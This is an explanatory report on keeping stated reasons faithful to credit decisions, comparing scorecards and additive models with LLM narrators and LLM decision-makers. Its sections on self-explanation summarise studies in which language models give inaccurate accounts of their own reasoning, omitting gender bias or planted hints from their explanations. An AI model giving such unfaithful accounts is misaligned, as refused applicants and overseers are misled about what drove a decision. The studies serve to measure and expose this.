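# Interpretable models that decide and language models that assist: keeping stated reasons true to the decision

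## What it means to separate the decision from its explanation

An automated system can make a decision with one component and explain it with another. Suppose a person applies for a loan, and the lender's scorecard, a table that awards points for things like income and past repayments, gives a total below the pass mark. The lender refuses the loan and sends a letter with the reasons. In some systems, a large language model (LLM) that took no part in the scoring writes that letter. The applicant sees only the letter, but the scorecard and the LLM work in quite different ways, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the refusal.

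The *decision component* determines the outcome. Here it is the scorecard together with its pass mark, since the score alone doesn't determine who is refused. The *narrator* is the separate component that puts the reasons into words. The *decision record* holds what someone would need to recompute the decision later: the inputs, the model version, the outcome, and the *contribution* of each factor, which is the amount it added to or subtracted from the score relative to a stated reference point.

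*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) defines an LLM as an AI system that processes and generates human-like text from patterns learned in vast datasets. The LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, adds one to the text, and repeats. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a textbook chapter, contrasts LLMs, which model sequences of text, with credit scores, which estimate the chance of a future default. An LLM can draw on the contributions behind a refusal if the prompt contains them, but it can also write a fluent paragraph about why the loan failed without any access to the calculation.

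### Models a person can read, and explanations added afterwards

An *inherently interpretable model* is one whose own calculation a person can read and repeat. The simplest is a linear model, which Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where a₀ is a baseline, each x is a feature of the case and each k is its weight. Every term is a separate amount, so the model's output comes already broken into parts. A generalized additive model replaces each kx with a curve f(x), which lets a feature matter a lot in one range and hardly at all in another, and it still only adds the results up. The explainable boosting machine, a modern model of this kind from Microsoft Research, learns its curves from data, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) credits it with exact explanations of single predictions for just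 this reason.

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output, produced afterwards by another method. Lenders and researchers use one when the model is too complicated to read. The best known method in credit is SHAP, which estimates how much each feature moved a given prediction by averaging the feature's effect over combinations of the other features. It produces a table with one SHAP value per feature, which measures that feature's contribution relative to a base level.

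*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the classic case against relying on such accounts. If a simple model built to explain a complicated one matched it perfectly, nobody would need the complicated one. So the two must sometimes disagree, and an explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which ones. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation can give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions, even though the original never used race.

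This argument applies most strongly to explanations that are themselves predictive models. The same caution applies to SHAP values, though they are a different kind of explanation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), a study of a credit model with an LLM narrator, calls a set of SHAP values "evidence about a model, not a transcript of it".

The claim that a model is interpretable by design also needs to be checked, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention weights in language-processing models, which researchers had treated as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them. A short additive model is easy to check because anyone can redo the sum, but the meaning of its terms can still be unclear. Mumuni and Mumuni note that when features are correlated, a coefficient is no longer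 an adequate guide to how much its feature contributes.

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. Their example of an explanation that is only plausible is close to the loan letter. A separate "generator" learns from human-written explanations to produce text about another model's decisions. It is trained to write what people would write, and nothing ensures that its text reflects how the other model decides. They consider a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with such a text attached and takes the text for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge acts on it.

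Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that readers cannot test faithfulness by judging an explanation's quality. A tool could highlight random meaningful words whenever a model's answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with the tool because the highlights would signal which answers were right, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. If people could tell whether an explanation was faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg add, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. That last step assumes an opaque model. When the decision component is a scorecard, a person with the decision record can check the letter against the sum, which is much of the reason for using a scorecard.

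In their view, faithfulness also comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no verdict is too blunt for a letter that gives three true reasons and one false one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If a letter lists missed payments as a reason for refusal, the same application with fewer missed payments should score higher.

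### Where an LLM can sit

An LLM can do other jobs around a decision component besides writing the letter. It can be used in four places that matter, and an error reaches the applicant differently from each.

| Place | What the LLM does | How its error reaches the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Proposes features, rules or tests before any case arrives | Through every decision the finished model makes |
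| Preparing inputs | Turns documents into facts that the decision component reads | Through a wrong input to a correct calculation |
| Wording reasons | Turns the decision record into text | Through a false reason, while the outcome stays as it was |
| Advising a reviewer | Gives a person a summary, a second opinion or a draft | Through that person's judgement |

A single system can fill several of these places. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), an LLM writes ten feature definitions in ordinary language and extracts a yes-or-no value for each one from every case. A logistic regression (a linear model whose output is a probability) then classifies the cases, which include data about home-equity credit. The regression is readable, but its inputs are values that the LLM produced.

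*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to couple language models with executable rules, three of which match the table. As "Author", the LLM drafts rules, which a checker tests and a person adopts. As "Sensor", it reads a document and proposes facts, each with a verbatim quotation, and a rule accepts a fact only if the quotation occurs in the source. As "Translator", it turns a person's question into a query and the rules' proof into prose. All thirteen patterns share the same conditions, including that rules decide and that the system stores every model answer with its date, prompt and inputs so that someone can replay the run.

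In the advisory place, unlike the others, a person makes the decision, and an LLM may then write the explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues for distinguishing a coherent rationale for a choice from an account that tracks what produced it. A reviewer's decision comes with no table of contributions to compare with the LLM's text, so a comparison is possible only if the reviewer writes down their reasons first.

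*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on LLM-supported decisions and sorted the LLM's part into 17 roles, including data processor, formalizer (which turns a described problem into variables and constraints) and source of second opinions. In 10 papers the LLM explained the output of an external model, for instance by putting SHAP values into words, and in 19 it explained its own prediction. The two kinds of explanation can look much alike, but someone can check the first against the external model's calculation, while the LLM's hidden computation behind the second is much harder to inspect. The review found that many of the papers on explainers did not evaluate or discuss faithfulness at all.

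But an external model provides a check only if the LLM also receives that model's reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), a study of credit models, tests LLMs both as translators, which receive a ranking of the important features, and as autonomous explainers, which have to infer it. It concludes that LLMs are best used as narrative interfaces to auditable rankings.

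An experiment by Chappidi and colleagues shows what can happen without such a ranking. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 100 radiology reports on suspected blood clots in the lung and asked it to explain a positive verdict and, separately, a negative one. For one report, it cited the same small filling defect in both explanations. It called the defect "indicative of a pulmonary embolism" when the verdict was positive, and possibly below the diagnostic threshold when the verdict was negative. In some other cases, it pointed out a likely error in the verdict it had to support. But the researchers had set both verdicts, so neither explanation could have described how a real model reached one.

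### The explainability barrier

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (Jansen and Pehlke, 2025) puts the boundary between readable and unreadable parts elsewhere. In its two-layer design, an LLM at the bottom supplies suggestions and estimates, and a standard analytical procedure on top combines them in fixed, visible steps. The line between the layers is the *explainability barrier*, and a person can follow and audit the reasoning only above it.

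In one of the procedures, Question-Option-Criteria, LLM agents in the roles of different stakeholders list the options and criteria, give each criterion a weight, and rate each option against each criterion. The procedure multiplies the ratings by the weights, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Anyone can see afterwards which criterion contributed most to the result, but not why an agent rated an option at four rather than two.

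Jansen and Pehlke evaluated the procedure on 102 investment proposals from a decentralized autonomous organization, an online body whose members vote on spending. The members had approved 70. The procedure approved 97 when it used the small open-weight model OSS-20b and 27 when it used GPT-5. The steps above the barrier were the same in both runs, so the difference came from below it. Jansen and Pehlke acknowledge that their design exposes structured traces but leaves the LLM's own reasoning opaque.

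The barrier is a useful idea for lending because it raises the question of what lies below it. When a scorecard works from verified figures and an LLM only writes the letter, everything that determines the outcome is above the barrier. If an LLM supplies the figures, part of the decision is below the barrier, even if the scorecard is still readable.

### A credit system laid out this way

*An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision-making processes*, by Quirini, Guerra and Mariani, describes a concrete system for household lending. Quirini works at the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena, and Guerra and Mariani work at the credit bureau Experian. This report calls the system "the Edinburgh layout" because the University of Edinburgh Business School hosts the paper.

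The decision component approves an application (green), rejects it (red) or refers it to a person (yellow). To do this, it combines a statistical score for the risk of default, an affordability index built from ratios such as debt to income, a set of yes-or-no rules about the applicant's past behaviour, and a projection of the loan's profit.

The system uses generative AI only at this point, when it sends the result and its supporting indicators to an LLM that works by retrieval-augmented generation. Software first fetches relevant passages from a store of laws, codes of conduct and the bank's own credit policies, and the LLM bases its writing on them. The LLM checks whether the proposed outcome complies with the law and the bank's policy, and flags elements that need revision or escalation. It also writes the explanation, as a table or in prose, for compliance staff and credit analysts.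 When it finds too little material to rely on, it abstains and passes the case to a human.

Quirini and colleagues state that the generative layer "does not alter the original decision logic", and the scoring formula does stay the same. But the LLM can still affect what happens to an applicant, because a flag can send a case back for revision and a later passage describes the layer as "verifying, justifying, or refining the outcome". They also propose using the layer's findings to adjust the scoring thresholds over time, so its output would help shape the scoring model. They do not claim that the scoring core is inherently interpretable, and they report no test results.

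Their sample explanation cites a 33% instalment burden and a projected loss of €640, and concludes that the request fails the thresholds in Section 2.3 of the bank's policy. Retrieval can confirm that Section 2.3 exists and what it requires, but someone has to check the calculation to confirm that those two figures, rather than one of the behavioural rules, turned the application red.

### Two links

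For a letter to be faithful, the decision record must match the mechanism that decided the case, and the letter's text must match the record.

A record can fail to match the mechanism by leaving part of it out. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a payment that goes through because its fraud score of 0.72 is below the review threshold of 0.75. If the payment later proves fraudulent, an investigator has to work out whether the score was wrong, the threshold was wrong for that type of payment, or the problem was how they combined. A log of scores alone isn't enough to determine this. A record can also describe the wrong model. Pratama and Tseng's credit model merges the outputs of five separate models, and they computed SHAP values for the merged model because values from one of the five would describe a model that was not making the decision. With a scorecard,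 the record can be the calculation itself, without approximation, but it can still omit a manager's override or a policy rule that refused the application before scoring.

Work on LLM narrators mostly examines whether the text matches the record it was written from. In the usual pipeline, described in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a model makes a prediction, software ranks the SHAP values by size, and the top features go into a prompt from which the LLM writes its account. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) check this account by having another LLM extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, then comparing these with the SHAP table. They state that they assume the table is faithful to the model. A perfect result on their test means that the text matches the table, including any errors the table contains about the model.

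The LLM's text can also be wrong when the table is correct. In one audited credit case, Pratama and Tseng gave a small LLM (2.7 billion parameters) the four factors that mattered most and the direction of each. The LLM described three of them as raising the risk, although the table listed them as lowering it. One case with a model this small is not enough to estimate the error rate of the stronger LLMs now available.

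## Why the language model is kept out of the decision

The main alternative to a scorecard with an LLM narrator is a single LLM that reads the application, decides, and gives its own reasons. It is simpler to build because it needs no separate scoring model, and it can use documents that a scorecard can't. Companies already sell the decision step as a service. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announces a service for "questions with bounded answers", and its developer guide, *Decisions*, lists the uses as checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. The announcement is about small steps such as routing a request, but a developer could pose a loan decision as the same kind of question.

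There are two reasons not to let an LLM make the decision. The stronger one is that an LLM's account of its own decision is less dependable than a sum that anyone can redo. The other is that an LLM without special training also makes worse decisions from the tables of figures that lenders mostly use.

### How researchers test a self-explanation

A *self-explanation* is an LLM's own account of why it gave an answer. Researchers can't see the calculation behind the answer, so they test the explanation by editing part of the input. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the edited part, the explanation has left out a cause.

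In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each described with a few good traits, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and traits in more than 80% of cases and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

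The example follows a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, one of the first to document the problem. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

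Even reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, can leave out what changed their answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 on multiple-choice questions from two standard exam collections, adding a hint that pointed to one option. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. By Young's account, when the hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a longer chain is not evidence of fuller disclosure.

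Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The rates ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the model's family and training method predicted them better than its size did. A keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of the answer text, which is what an applicant would read in a letter. These rates depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

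Researchers also disagree about what such a test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a hint might draw a model's attention to option B, and the model might then work out a sound argument for B and rely on it. This is a fair objection to calling the whole chain false, but it is less help to a refused applicant, because the missing factor could be the one that changed the decision.

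Matton and colleagues go beyond planted hints and test every concept in a question. An auxiliary LLM lists the concepts, such as a patient's vital signs, and rewrites the question with one of them altered or removed. The *causal effect* of a concept C in question x is

CE(x, C) = average over the altered values c′ of D( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero when they are the same. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present C as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two across its concepts. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their influence, and a negative score means that they favour the concepts that mattered less.

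The researchers ran this on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses per question. The ranges in brackets are 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

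The intervals are too wide to rank the models, and all three models are now old, but the pattern behind the scores is more informative. On the bias questions, the two GPT models' explanations nearly always cited what the people were doing and nearly always left out who they were, regardless of which had changed the answer. In a medical case about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, removing her mental status on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing anything else (an effect of 0.32). Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental status but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

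### Explanations that help to predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, reaches a more favourable result and criticises the earlier methods. It argues that tests that rely on tricking a model stop working as models get harder to trick. It also objects to editing one concept at a time, because models may respond to combinations of concepts and because the edits can produce impossible cases. When its researchers applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, some of the resulting patients made no medical sense.

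They used pairs of real records instead, drawn from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two records in a pair differ in at most two features. A model answers the first record and explains itself. A second LLM then predicts the model's answer to the other record, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

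gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, it adds 8 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 27%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

This is compatible with the hint studies. An explanation that correctly says chest pain mattered will help an observer predict decisions about many similar patients, even if it omits another factor. The hint studies test for that omission, using influences that a model has little reason to mention. Individual explanations can also be badly wrong even when explanations help on average. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting LLMs to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It stayed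 on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

The models seem to have had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts, and the researchers don't read most of these failures as concealment. In the income data, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the two records differed in education, while differences in sex and race had almost no effect. This is still a problem for a lender, because its letters have to get the most relevant facts right.

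Even the largest improvement left nearly two thirds of the observer's errors. With a scorecard, the observer would make no errors, because anyone can redo the sum for the altered application.

One finding is that LLMs' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than explanations by other LLMs that had given the same answer, even when the other LLMs were stronger. That advantage may not hold over a separate narrator, because the other LLMs had to guess, whereas a narrator can work from the scorecard's contributions.

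### LLMs as credit classifiers

Studies of credit models usually report the ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. Random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) compared three small LLMs with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The data were about 396,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub, with 21 features each. LightGBM was trained on 80% of the loans. The LLMs were given no examples, only a prompt that listed a loan's features and asked for the probability of repayment. LightGBM scored 0.73, Gemma-2-9B 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.61. Averaging LightGBM with the best LLM gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

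They then asked each LLM whether a given feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all, and compared the answers with SHAP values computed on a sample of 250 loans. All three LLMs answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower. But in the SHAP values for Gemma, the most accurate of the three, high ratios counted in the borrower's favor.

The test has limits. The question about each feature did not include a loan application, so the answer is closer to a general statement about lending than to an explanation of one decision. The SHAP values are also estimates from only four random orderings of the features, and even these took about 440 model calls per loan. A lender that let an LLM decide would need roughly that many calls for every refusal it wanted to check.

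Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a stated reason is true to the decision. In LightGBM, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment, while in all three LLMs it lowered it. A letter that explained the rate's effect as the LLMs did would look more sensible, but the explanation would be false if LightGBM made the decision.

Current models are far stronger than these, but the little evidence from 2026 suggests the same is true of LLMs without special training. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave twelve labelled examples to Claude Sonnet 5 and asked it to predict defaults among 2,000 credit card clients. It scored 0.72, against 0.79 for a random forest (another model made of many trees) and 0.73 for logistic regression, which a person can read. The LLM caught 47% of the defaulters and the forest 37%, but the LLM flagged about 20%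 of all clients and the forest 12%. A lender could also catch more defaulters with the forest by lowering its threshold for flagging clients.

Telling the LLM to act as a trained random forest made no significant difference, and neither did telling it which features the forest relied on most. Giving it the forest's actual probability for each client raised its score to 0.78. Adding the LLM's output to the forest's inputs improved nothing, since the LLM had worked from the same columns. This is a small study of one LLM on one dataset, and thinking mode was turned off, so it doesn't show how much better the LLM might do with time to reason.

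The largest test comes from the payments company Visa. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how many card transactions of a rare, undisclosed class each model caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. On a sample of 10,000 transactions, no frontier LLM working from a prompt alone caught any. But each generation did better on a measure that doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, and GPT-6 Astra gave the target transactions an average score of 0.26, compared with 0.09 for the rest. Coarse scoring is part of the problem, because the Decisions API returned fewer than 50 distinct scores for the 10,000 transactions, which leaves few places to set the threshold.

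The same paper also has the best evidence against keeping LLMs out on grounds of accuracy. The team fine-tuned a small LLM, Llama 3.2 1B, on billions of labelled transactions. It caught 38.3% of the target class, compared with 37.5% for Visa's production model and 8.1% for LightGBM. Averaging the LLM with the production model raised the figure to 45.9%. Some of the advantage came from merchant names, which the LLM read as text and the tree models received only as numeric codes. The result may therefore not carry over to a loan application made up mostly of figures, but it shows that an LLM does not always do worse on tabular data.

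But this LLM outputs only a probability, without an explanation, so Dou and colleagues had to swap one feature at a time to find out how it worked. They found that it treats a product code as a key for looking up that code's past record. It also gives larger amounts higher scores, although large and small amounts had similar rates of the target class in the training data. The team reports that repeatable predictions depend on keeping the input format, padding, software and hardware the same, down to the low-level GPU code. A scorecard needs none of this for a *replay*, which means running the decision component again on stored or altered inputs.

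### Making the language model itself readable

Two lines of work try to keep the LLM in the decision and still give exact reasons. *It's 2025* (Baker, 2025) introduces Narrative Learning, in which the model is a set of written instructions. One LLM, the "overseer", sees examples that earlier instructions classified correctly and incorrectly, and writes better instructions. A cheaper LLM, the "underling", applies them to each case. These steps repeat until accuracy on held-out data stops improving, and the final system takes a majority vote of three sets of instructions. One set, for predicting who survived the *Titanic*, has four rules. The first predicts death for anyone travelling with four or more siblings or spouses.

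If the underling follows the rules, the explanation is exact, because a person could follow the same rules and reach the same result. Baker disguised the datasets so that the LLMs couldn't use what they already knew about them, and the method beat seven baselines, most of them standard explainable models, on five of the six datasets. The exception was South German Credit, a lending dataset disguised as data on coral reefs, where the method scored 0.681, slightly below the 0.691 from always guessing the more common outcome. Only one of the explainable models, RuleFit, beat that guess, at 0.710, so the dataset is hard for the other methods too.

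The more basic problem is that the underling may not follow the rules. One model that Baker tried, phi-4, could not, and Baker did not analyse the underlings' reasoning. Ordinary software can carry out instructions as definite as the *Titanic* rules, in which case the LLM has helped to build the model but takes no part in any decision. If the instructions are vague enough to need an LLM's judgement, the reasons for that judgement are as hidden as before.

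The other approach changes the LLM's internal design. The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to route its output through named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a layer placed just before the step that scores each possible next word. In outline, the score of a word y becomes

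score(y) = a₁w₁(y) + a₂w₂(y) + … + aₙwₙ(y) + rest(y)

where each a is the strength of one concept in the text so far, each w(y) is that concept's pull towards the word y, and the last term holds whatever the named concepts don't cover. The concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the team built by tagging millions of documents. The sum is exact, and a user can turn a concept up or down and see the output change.

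The loss in performance appears modest. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The team also found that larger models sent more of their output through the concepts and less through the remainder, so the method may improve with scale.

For lending, this would be a real advance over an LLM that only describes its reasons, because the concepts are part of the calculation. It still falls short of a scorecard. Although it has the same form as a linear model, a large neural network computes the concept strengths, and that part stays below what Jansen and Pehlke call the explainability barrier. A lender could show that a concept labelled "financial distress" pushed the decision towards refusal, but it would be much harder to show how the network detected distress in a given application, or that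 the label fits what the concept responds to.

### Human underwriters misreport their reasons too

People can also be wrong about their own reasons, so it may seem unfair to reject LLMs for this fault. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little access to their own mental processes and often answer such questions from shared beliefs about what usually causes what. Gemma's answer about debt looks similar, because it matched what people would usually say about debt but differed from what the measurements showed.

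An LLM is easier to test than an underwriter in one respect. A researcher can give an LLM the same application 50 times, then change one fact and give it the new version another 50 times. This wouldn't work with an underwriter, who would remember the application from the first time.

So the objection holds when LLMs are compared with human underwriters, but not when they are compared with a scorecard, whose reasons don't depend on introspection. It also exposes a gap in the arrangement. In the Edinburgh layout, the system refers its "yellow" cases to a person, and the reasons on file for those cases will be that person's account of their own decision. Keeping the LLM out of the decision doesn't make that account any more faithful.

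### Evidence in free text

The other serious objection is that a scorecard can't process free text. Golec and AlabdulJalil (2025), in *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk*, a review of 60 papers, point out that such text may contain important information about a borrower. Their examples are executives' comments, economic news and analysts' reports, which matter more for lending to companies than to households.

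*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) measured what text can add, using eight industrial datasets that mix ordinary columns with written passages. With only the text left, GPT-4o-mini scored a ROC-AUC of 0.687 without any examples. Two strong tabular models, given 16 labelled examples each, scored about 0.54, barely better than chance. On a separate set of 32 datasets without such passages, the LLM roughly matched a tabular model given 16 examples.

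However, sixteen examples is very few. On the 24 best-known of those 32 datasets, the leading tabular model rose from 0.696 with 4 examples to 0.845 with 64, overtaking every LLM in the study, while the LLMs gained little after 16. A bank with years of loan records has far more than 64 examples, but a new lender, or one entering an unfamiliar market, is closer to the situation where the LLM did well.

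GPT-4o-mini also did slightly worse with the text and the columns together (0.677) than with the text alone, so it was not good at combining the two. This suggests using the LLM to turn a passage into a stated fact, such as the end date of a job contract, and the scorecard to give that fact a fixed weight. The applicant can then dispute the fact, and anyone can see how much it counted. The drawback is that anything else in the passage has no effect on the decision unless the scorecard has a place for it.

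## How an interpretable model decides and yields its reasons

A scorecard has several rows for each factor. For card utilisation, the share of a credit limit that a borrower is using, one row might give 90 points for less than 20%, the next 60 points for 20% to 50%, and the last 30 points for anything higher. Each applicant falls into one row per factor, and the decision rule is

total = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, approve if total ≥ T

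where each p is the number of points for one factor and T is the pass mark.

### From past loans to points and curves

The points come from records of past loans. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the conventional method. Each row first gets a *weight of evidence*, which compares how common the row is among borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who didn't:

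weight of evidence = ln( share of defaulters in the row / share of non-defaulters in the row )

If 20% of defaulters but only 10% of non-defaulters fall into a row, its weight is ln 2, or about 0.69. A logistic regression then finds a multiplier for each factor that accounts for overlap between factors. The lender rescales the results into points, usually so that more points mean less risk. Each row gives every applicant the same number of points, so high utilisation has the same effect on the score in a fifteen-year credit file without a missed payment as in a two-year file with several.

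Turning regression coefficients into whole points loses some accuracy. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) presents a method that avoids this step by learning the points table directly from the data. A person can still add up the score by hand.

A scorecard also has jumps between its rows. In the example above, a borrower at 51% utilisation gets 30 points fewer than one at 49%. An additive model can use smooth curves instead:

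ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the probability of default, and the left-hand side is its *log-odds*, a scale on which the effects of separate factors can add up. Each f with one number is the curve for one factor. Those with two numbers are optional pairwise terms, which depend on two factors together. The lender refuses applicants whose sum is above a cutoff, which works like the pass mark.

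Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, explain how an explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves. The software fits a small decision tree that uses only one factor to predict the model's current errors, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, and moves on to the next factor. After the last factor it returns to the first, for as many as ten thousand iterations. When training ends, the software merges all the small trees for each factor into a single curve. To score an applicant, the model reads one value off each curve and adds the values up.

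*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes a common method for selecting pairwise terms. The method fits the single-factor curves first, then adds pairs one at a time, each time choosing the pair that most reduces the remaining error.

### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies decides the case. A short one for lending might be: refuse if the applicant missed two or more payments in the past year; otherwise refuse if card utilisation is above 90% and the credit history is shorter than two years; otherwise approve. A decision tree starts with one question, and each answer leads either to another question or to an outcome.

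The classic way to fit a tree is to start at the top and pick whichever question best separates good loans from bad ones at that point, without considering later questions. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) instead fit optimal trees, choosing all the questions together by solving one large optimisation problem. The problem grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so the method works best for shallow trees, which are also the easiest to read. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that uses only yes-or-no questions and can prove that its tree is the best one under its own criteria. They found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train.

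The reason for a refusal is the rule that applied, or the path of answers through the tree. This reason is exact, but it doesn't include how much each condition mattered, so a lender can't use it to rank the conditions along a path. It can also be incomplete. Suppose an applicant has three missed payments, 95% utilisation and a one-year history. The lender refuses the application under the first rule in the example above, and a letter giving missed payments as the reason is correct. But without the missed payments, the lender would still have refused it under the second rule. To find this out, the lender has to rerun the case without them.

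### Choosing the reference point

To find the reasons for a refusal, a lender using a scorecard has to compare the applicant's points on each factor with other applicants' points, because some factors offer fewer points than others. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that requires US lenders to give reasons for a refusal, describes two acceptable comparisons (*Comment for 1002.9*, comment 9(b)(2)-5). The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

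The choice can change the main reason in the letter. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant scores 155. "Recent inquiries" counts lenders' recent requests for the applicant's credit report, and fewer requests earn more points. A shortfall is the reference average minus the applicant's points.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
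|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Card utilisation | 30 | 55 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of history | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Recent inquiries | 45 | 30 | −15 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 155 | 205 | 50 | 250 | 95 |

The ranking of the applicant's problems depends on the comparison group, even though the application, the points and the outcome stay the same. Compared with people who just pass, the applicant's biggest problem is length of history, and payment history comes third. The two swap places when the comparison is with all applicants. The applicant does better on recent inquiries than people who just pass, but slightly worse than the average applicant.

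This happens because people who just pass often have weak payment histories too, but make up for it with the length of those histories. Comparing the applicant with them shows what separated the applicant from approval, which is closer to what a refused person wants to know. The shortfalls against people who just pass add up to 50 points, near the 45 that the applicant lacked, while the shortfalls against all applicants add up to 95.

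Reaching the reference average on the factor given as the main reason would not be enough for approval in either comparison. The total would be 185 if the applicant's length of history earned the just-pass average of 50 points, and 195 if payment history earned the all-applicant average of 100, and both totals are refusals. In both comparisons, the applicant would have to reach the reference average on at least two factors to pass.

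Once the lender has chosen a reference, the contributions in a purely additive model are exact. For factor j,

contribution = fⱼ(applicant's value) − average of fⱼ over the reference group

and the contributions add up to the whole difference between the applicant's score and the reference group's average score. In a scorecard, fⱼ is simply the points, so a contribution is a shortfall with the sign reversed. SHAP would give the same answer, because a factor adds the same amount whatever the other factors are.

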